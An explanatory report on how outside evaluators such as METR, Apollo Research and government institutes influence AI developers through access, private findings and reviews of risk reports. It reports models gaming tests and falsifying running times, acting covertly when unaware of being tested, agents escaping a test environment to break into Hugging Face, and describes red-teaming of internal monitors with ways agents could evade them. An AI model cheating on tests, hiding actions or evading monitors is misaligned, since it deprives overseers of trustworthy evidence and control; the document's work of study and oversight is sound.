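# How outside evaluators influence AI developers without the power to decide

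## Who the evaluators are and what would count as influence

External evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company who test its models or examine how it handles their risks. They include nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms. The companies that build the most advanced models hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are, and an outsider who examines that evidence gives the public more to rely on than the company's word.

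Most evaluators have no decision rights, meaning the formal power to approve, delay or forbid a training run, a release or an internal use of a model. They have influence when a developer acts differently, or at a different time, than it would have without them. Where that can happen depends on how the developer reaches its decision.

### How a developer decides to release a model

The process starts from a written safety policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is met if a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate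 science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another, on the automation of AI research, is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

The developer's own staff then test the model in two stages. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes both. In the capability assessment, staff establish whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, and in the mitigation assessment they judge whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice, this process tends to repeat. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is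 safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described it as testing, then fixes, then more testing, until the developer decides.

Executives decide whether to deploy a model. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether it is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI was preparing another version of the policy in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

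When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it gives its arguments about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI warned that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The company then ran further evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026 that the model had reached it. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level, and the designation required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

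Outsiders can take part in either stage of testing, and some now review risk reports, but they have no part in the sign-off. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement rather than replace internal safety processes and corporate governance, and it lets the developer choose when to bring in assessors and how deep they go. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Transluce, a research nonprofit, plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to judge whether a model is ready for the public. That would bring Transluce closer to the decision but give it no share in making it.

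Anthropic does not present this arrangement as the ideal. In its policy, it recommends that third parties ultimately determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. That would come close to giving third parties the right to decide.

### The evaluators and their work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it acknowledges making significant use of the free model access they provide. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the same risk of humans losing control. Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers'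 intentions, and SecureBio measures what models can do in biology.

The largest government evaluator to describe its methods at length is Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, for autonomous action and for effects on society, and it tests the strength of their safeguards. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If those turn up something worrying, staff spend a week or two testing manually, trying harder to draw out what the model can do. A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of testing by experts, sometimes with trials that compare how people perform a task with and without the model. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly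 the US AI Safety Institute. The two signed an agreement and began joint testing.

Among commercial firms, the consultancy Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Its people work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees. Accenture had agreed in January to buy Faculty, a British AI company. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR he estimates that the whole field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

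These organisations do three different jobs. One is testing a model to find out what it can do, as SecureBio does. Another is checking whether the evidence supports a developer's argument. METR (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This is a criticism of the case for safety, and a model can be harmless even if the case for its harmlessness is poor. When METR reviewed the next report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

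Auditing a company means comparing its claims or conduct with a stated standard. Little work in AI does this, and most of what people loosely call AI auditing is testing or claim-checking. METR has declined to call itself an auditor for its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which it described as informal pilots or research collaborations. It lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had signed non-disclosure agreements. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and no one had formally committed to using its findings in a release decision. The AI Security Institute likewise considers the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for such tests do not exist.

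The Forum sorts third-party assessments by what they do for the developer, and names three functions:

- Confirmation. The assessor works within the developer's own methods. It may rerun tests to see whether the results hold, review whether a test measures what it should, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe.
- Robustness. The assessor brings methods of its own, including attempts to break the safeguards as an attacker would, and sees whether the developer's conclusion survives.
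- Supplementation. The assessor lends expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a specialised or classified field.

Each function gives outsiders a different way to influence the developer. Rerunning a test can expose a mistake in the developer's evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who follow the written procedure often uncover errors in the original set-up. An assessor with its own methods can find a danger that nobody inside had thought to look for. A supplementary assessor can probably influence the decision most easily, because the developer wanted the answer, but it is also answering the developer's question. The scheme comes from the companies, and in all three functions the outsider supplies evidence for somebody else's judgement.

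### From GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tried several versions of the model but could not fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. OpenAI conceded, in a system card passage that METR quotes, that judging certain risks reliably would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

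Governments came next. The British institute began building its team in November 2023. Within about a year, it had reported results on four models from major companies and carried out several pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before customers get it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments have a role in setting risk thresholds.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, introducing risk reports and the aim of having independent outsiders review them. The new version also softened the standard that a reviewer could hold the company to, because it dropped the earlier commitment to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. In April the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, gained the power to request such reviews and approve the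 choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. Meanwhile METR was running a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which became its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The pace picked up after July 2026, when OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 12 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication (both lists are reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month six companies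 signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

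### Four degrees of influence

A developer can respond to an evaluator in ways that cost it very little or a great deal. Four degrees cover most of the range:

1. The developer rewords a document. A system card gains a caveat, or a risk report drops a claim that the evidence could not carry.
2. The developer repairs a fault, such as a gap in the software that monitors its agents, and otherwise carries on as before.
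3. The developer changes a safeguard or a procedure, so that later models also come under the new arrangement.
4. The developer changes a release or training decision: it delays a model, restricts who can use it, halts a training run or cancels a launch.

The degrees of influence are ordered by how much the developer gives up, which is a rough and sometimes bad guide to the gain in safety. Fixing a serious flaw may protect more people than delaying a launch by a week. One degree of influence can also lead to another. Under a policy with thresholds, a statement that a model has crossed one gives the developer new duties, as it did for Astra, so an evaluator who gets that statement changed may also change what the developer has to do.

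### The attribution problem

Whichever degree a change belongs to, someone still has to show that the evaluator caused it. In an invented case, a developer runs a program that monitors its AI agents for forbidden actions. On March 3, one of its engineers notices that the program stops recording after the first thousand actions in a session, and schedules a repair for April 4. On March 10, an outside evaluator who knows nothing of this reports the same gap. The developer repairs it on March 14 and, in its next system card, thanks the evaluator for helping to identify a weakness.

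The engineers would have closed the gap anyway, but the evaluator brought the repair forward by three weeks, which counts as modest influence. The system card is accurate, but a reader would conclude from it that the evaluator had closed the gap. If the engineer's note had instead been undated and in a queue with four hundred others, the outside report might have been the only reason anyone acted, but people outside the company couldn't tell the two cases apart.

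Influence can also be missed. A developer that expects an evaluation may fix problems beforehand, so the evaluator finds nothing and gets no credit. This effect is plausible but very hard to document. The AI Security Institute partly has it in mind when it calls independent evaluation a critical part of "incentivising best efforts at improving safety".

The order of dated events is the most helpful evidence of influence. The case is strong if the developer's records show that it discovered a fault after the evaluator's report, but weak if a repair was already under way. The evidence can also be mixed, as it was in a pilot review at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, 2026, and they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production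 safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two nonprofits had not verified the patches, and they noted that OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise. If OpenAI's account is right, the evaluators can reasonably claim some credit for the patches, but hardly any for the expansion.

Statements by both sides are also useful, especially when they run against the speaker's interest, as when a company admits that it had missed something or an evaluator volunteers that the company was already working on it. Developers like to look responsive and evaluators like to look useful, so both may accept an account that overstates the evaluator's influence. Agreement alone is weak evidence of influence. After METR published an assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish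 wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy. If the company then changed course, either its own analysis or METR's could have caused the change.

Outside observers disagree about motives even when the facts are public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the November agreements to political pressure, while Zvi wrote that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

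The third kind of evidence is comparison with companies that no outsider examined. If they made the same change in the same month, the cause was probably something that affected the whole industry, such as a new law or a publicised accident. This test is weak for AI so far because only about a dozen companies have safety policies, and those that allow outside evaluation may well be the ones that would have improved anyway. Comparing two similar systems from the same company, only one of which outsiders examined, would partly avoid this problem, but it would require records that developers rarely publish.

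## What evaluators are allowed to see

A developer decides what to show an evaluator, including internal records, and that choice limits how much influence the evaluator can have. A developer can easily dismiss a finding about the wrong version of a model, and an evaluator who has never seen the company's own test results cannot point out mistakes in them.

### The complaint of 2024

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that METR did not routinely test the leading companies' models before release, contrary to what many people in AI safety believed in 2024. METR seemed to have had no special access since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. The blog found only one recent public case of a developer giving an evaluator early access. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the British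 institute, but left the models' safety training in place and did not let the testers fine-tune them.

AI Lab Watch did not accept developers' red-teaming as a substitute for outside evaluation. In red-teaming, experts in a field such as biology try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. A red-teamer typically spends about ten hours with a model, while an evaluation team uses standardised tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours building.

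The complaint no longer applies to the leading companies. By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the results of pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It had also published attacks on the systems both companies use to monitor their own AI agents. Apollo Research wrote in May 2026 that it was working with all the frontier developers on pre-deployment tests. The dispute is now about how much outsiders see. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al.) still found that evaluators received inconsistent access to models and limited information that they often could not verify.

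### From the public product to the model's internals

An evaluator with access only to the public product can show what customers can get out of it. A successful attack is solid evidence because a customer could repeat it. Failure is weak evidence, since the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do and usage limits may allow too few runs for reliable statistics. The developer has also already decided to release the product by the time this testing begins.

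Early access through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's software send prompts to the model, allows evaluators to run the same tests while the results can still affect the release. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, because the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Evaluators can use it to establish whether a model did something under the tests described, but not that the model is unable to do it, because nobody can try every possible prompt and the result depends on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the model's abilities. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The developer may also keep changing the model after the test.

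A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse. To tell which, evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch off the filters around it. They can then estimate the worst the model could do if somebody defeated its safeguards. AI Lab Watch pointed out that this makes a negative result more convincing, because if experts fail even with the safeguards removed, ordinary users who face them will probably fail too. It suggested that developers either disable each safeguard for the testers or openly claim that users cannot get around it. Testing the unprotected model doesn't show whether users can get around the safeguards, so an evaluator who wants to judge them needs the protected version as well.

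The chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, helps an evaluator tell a real limit in the model's ability from a refusal or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). It can support claims about why a model acted as it did, but it cannot rule out other reasons, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model's internals into grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It also includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a short dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs the test 1,000 times has roughly a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can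 calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

White-box access adds the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs, and its gradients, which measure how changes inside the model would affect the output. Evaluators can use them to look for hidden behaviour and to attack the model from within. Researchers using such methods on openly available models have found dangerous abilities that prompting missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model. Even with full white-box access, an evaluator could not tell how the company uses the model or whether its staff follow the safety policy.

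### When a model recognises a test

A behavioural test helps predict what a model will do after release only if the model behaves roughly the same way in both settings. Suppose a model sabotages none of the tasks it identifies as tests and 20% of all others. If it identifies 90% of tests, the evaluator will see sabotage in only 2% of runs. More runs would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 20%.

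Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) presents this as the main reason to give outsiders access to model internals. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought will catch some cases, because models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test. The system cards of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all report such remarks. But a model can also recognize a test without writing so. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones, so an evaluator limited to the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

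In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to test whether awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. Removing the model's remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, those it tried to hide, from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In a related experiment, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An outsider with ordinary API access could not have run either experiment.

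The o3 results also show that behavioural tests remain useful. Even with the inserted remarks, the model acted covertly in nearly one run in five. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore still good evidence of a problem, even though passing is now weaker evidence of safety. Apollo goes further and holds that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That is a reasonable precaution, but experiments on a few models do not show that it is true of all models. Apollo's own work would also benefit from the access it recommends.

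Apollo asks for three things:

- Evaluators should receive, as a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations.
- If a developer suppresses a model's awareness of being tested during its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same through an equivalent interface.
- Outsiders should get any other form of access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

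The demand for parity seems the hardest to refuse on practical grounds, because the developer has already built the tools and found them useful.

### Documents, interviews and employee-like access

To check a company's argument that its models are safe, an evaluator needs the evidence behind it. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, it received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. For a later review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the material METR received included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

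With such documents, an evaluator can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the hidden passages would change a reader's mind. It cannot tell from the documents alone whether they are complete or accurate. Sometimes an evaluator gets much less. Charnock and colleagues recount that in one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could pass that assurance on but could not check it without seeing the results.

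Interviews can help show whether staff follow the written procedure. An evaluator can ask several people how the company approved a release, then compare their accounts with the policy and with each other. Employees may still be mistaken or guarded, especially if a manager is listening, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews.

Evaluators who have almost the same access as an employee can find documents and conversations that nobody thought to hand over. They can then make claims about how the company works from day to day, and the company is less able to show them only favourable evidence. They may still miss something that staff deliberately conceal.

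### Two scales for describing access

Developers, evaluators and regulators have often used the word "access" without agreeing on what it includes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not spell out what that means. To make the term more precise, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine them into three access levels:

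- AL1 consists of black-box access, including the chain of thought and helpful-only versions, together with basic information about training and safeguards. The authors consider it suitable for minor updates or models that pose little risk.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the responses of the safety filters and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests. It would suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
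- AL3 adds the full internals, a breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports and transcripts. It would suit a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days of testing, far longer than some evaluators have had. More of one kind of access does not fully make up for less of another. An evaluator with only a few days cannot make much use of many internal reports, and one with all the training data may still miss a backdoor without access to the model's internals.

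Charnock and colleagues believe developers could provide AL2 now. OpenAI and Anthropic have already provided parts of it by giving the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. The researchers match AL1 to the minimum the European code requires, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they based their levels on what companies have made public.

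*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust its conclusion. The levels cover the whole company as well as its models. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research.

| Level | Typical access | A conclusion it could support | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
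| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months with one system through an API, plus limited internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months, with grey-box access, internal safety arguments, decision records and interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
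| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records, several audit teams and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Methods of evasion that nobody had foreseen |

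The AALs differ mainly in whether auditors can detect deceit as well as error. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but must assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they can detect most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company exploits every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties.

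They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already carry out AAL-1, expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

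The two scales overlap but do not match. Charnock and colleagues, for instance, class access to a model's raw scores for each possible next piece of text as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues already include it at AAL-1. A report that describes an evaluator's access as "grey-box" or "AAL-1" is therefore most useful when it also lists what the evaluator saw.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic introduced a scheme of its own on October 15, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see much of this material and publish their conclusions. CNA reported the three tiers:

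1. Evaluators carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
3. Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second tier. METR, with six staff at the company, is the only one in this tier so far.

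Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These include its partnership with Accenture, which it had presented in September as embedded evaluation.

METR's staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

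Each exclusion limits what METR can conclude. Without customer data, it cannot directly check how people use or misuse the models. Anthropic has tried a partial remedy in a separate project. METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford analysed roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing the raw text, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. This kind of analysis can reveal broad patterns of use, but the researchers could not read individual conversations to check whether the analysis software had interpreted them correctly.

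Excluding privileged material could matter after an accident, when some of the most candid accounts may be in messages to lawyers. Architecture can also be relevant to risk. For example, an evaluator who relies on the chain of thought would want to know whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The evaluators therefore depend on Anthropic to recognise when a detail of the design matters. These exclusions place the third tier below AAL-3, at which auditors could examine any system, process or decision.

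### Why developers hold back

Leaks are the most obvious concern. AI Lab Watch acknowledged that early testers could reveal release dates, new features or embarrassing behaviour. Deeper access carries greater risks. A skilled tester can work out details of a model's size and design from its log-probabilities, and someone with a helpful-only model could use it to prepare a cyberattack. Evaluators who serve several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

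Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely, and the known record gives little reason to disagree, although attackers do target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and, in a separate, later incident, had systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. To limit the damage from a leak, METR sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Its team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

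Outside tests can also go wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic reported incidents in cybersecurity evaluations of its models. After the incidents, it paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the tests have resumed, with new requirements for the organisations that run them.

Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Anthropic said its early work with METR required "significant science and engineering support on our end". AI Lab Watch understood why deep access might be difficult, but not why sharing an API should be. A reader of its post passed on another explanation from someone at one of the companies, who said that external evaluators were slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. This is hearsay, but plausible. As a reason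 to limit access, it is also partly circular, because a company's staff have the time, tools and access that evaluators lack.

Charnock and colleagues think that technical measures and practices from other industries can probably deal with both the risk of leaks and the demands on staff time. Evaluators can study some of a model's internals through an API while the model stays on the developer's servers. For documents, a company can provide a reading room on its premises or accounts that expire automatically and record which files the evaluators open. Agreed standards and a single contact person would reduce the time spent on negotiation.

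Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, could go further by hiding the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. The developer then could not prepare a model for the particular questions. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use.

These measures make access easier and safer to give, but the developer still decides whether to give it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute.

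Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that taking part in an evaluation does not give an evaluator authority over it. Their framework counts evaluators as independent only if they can choose what to test without the provider's approval and can keep testing from one model release to the next. Under voluntary arrangements, even an evaluator with extensive access to one model has no guarantee of access to the next.

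## Test results and advice given in private

Evaluators usually tell the developer what they find before telling anyone else. A private report gives the company time to fix a fault before attackers learn of it, and it can include details that neither side wants to publish. Developers fix some of the reported problems within a day, but others remain a year later.

### From a finding to a repair

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's safety filter misses one kind of dangerous request. The evaluator repeats the attack to confirm that it works reliably, writes down the steps and sends them to a contact at the company. The contact reproduces the attack, judges how serious it is and finds the team responsible for the filter. That team changes the software or retrains the filter. Someone then runs the original attack again, along with variations on it, to see whether the fix works.

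A report may stall because the contact has no authority over the filter or because the responsible team has more urgent work. A repair may also stop only the exact attack in the report, and nobody will notice that slightly different ones still succeed unless somebody tries them.

Private reports lead to repairs most easily when the fault is specific and reproducible. An engineer who can reproduce an attack doesn't have to trust the evaluator's judgement or share its views about AI risk. The fault is in a particular piece of software, so it is clear who should repair it, and if the work takes only a few days, the team probably won't need permission from senior management. The team can then test the repair by repeating the original attack.

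A warning that a model tends to deceive people can be hard to act on. Staff can disagree about what the tests mean, and several teams may share responsibility. Fixing the problem may require another round of training, which is expensive and can make the model worse at something else. Even after retraining, no single test will show that the problem is gone.

Cheating by OpenAI's models shows how long such a problem can last. METR tested o3 before its release in April 2025 and found that it tried to game the tests in about 1–2% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. For example, it falsified its running times to make slow code appear fast. Fourteen months later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

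The two results don't establish a trend, since the models faced different tests and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI may also have worked hard on the problem in the meantime. But telling the company about the cheating, even in detail, was not enough to eliminate it.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research searched for specific faults in OpenAI's monitoring system during a pilot review from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The system uses an AI model to review what the company's internal agents do and flag suspicious behaviour for people to examine. The two researchers, one from each nonprofit, mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

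The evaluators had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Someone with ordinary access to OpenAI's models could not have done this work, because the faults were in the software around the models.

*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates that between 75% and 94% of agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of the activity of internal agents running on Codex, the company's coding product. When the review began, the system did not cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. One gap also left about 10% of eligible Codex activity unmonitored from May to July.

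The researchers also found ways for agents to evade the monitor, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Another weakness could have let Codex agents escape their restrictions and do anything their users were allowed to do. For at least one of the faults, the evaluators could not check whether an agent had ever exploited it.

The evaluators put their findings in a 61-page internal report, which went to OpenAI researchers and security staff. These were probably the right recipients, because they could reproduce the faults and repair them or pass them to engineers who could. CNA quotes OpenAI as saying the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system".

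How much credit the evaluators deserve varies from fault to fault. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap that left 10% of Codex activity unwatched before the review and closed it during the review, so the evaluators at most sped up the repair. They deserve much more credit for the faults they describe as novel. If nobody at OpenAI knew about a fault, the company would not have repaired it deliberately, although expanding the system might have removed it by accident.

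The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had patched the faults in its production safeguards, and they reviewed the system only as it stood on and before July 21. Checking the patches would take fairly little work compared with the original search, since an evaluator could start by repeating the attacks it had already written down. It would also need to try variations and make sure the larger system had no new gaps. METR, which was appointed as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI in November, may be able to do this if the arrangement extends to the monitoring system.

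METR's David Rein, one of the two people behind the OpenAI review, had earlier spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported in March that he had found several new vulnerabilities and that some had since been patched, which implies that others were still open. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

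Rein's exercise also produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a small set of tests of how well a model can think up attack strategies. A developer can reuse this material whenever it changes its monitor, so it may be more valuable than any one patch.

METR also concluded more broadly from the OpenAI review that the monitoring system had to withstand "deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" by the company's own agents. OpenAI can patch every fault in the report without meeting that standard, because a capable agent might find others. To meet it, the company would have to keep attacking its own system as its models improve, and probably redesign parts of the system. This advice is arguably more important than any of the individual faults, but OpenAI cannot finish acting on it by a particular date, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the company had followed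 it.

### Repairs credited to government institutes

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described improvements they had made after tests by CAISI and the AI Security Institute, the American and British government evaluators. The most precise account concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the product's design before it attacked the version customers were using.

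According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

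That demonstration probably mattered a great deal, because a working attack on a product already in use was hard to dispute. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. If nobody had been able to exploit the two faults, more urgent repairs might have come first.

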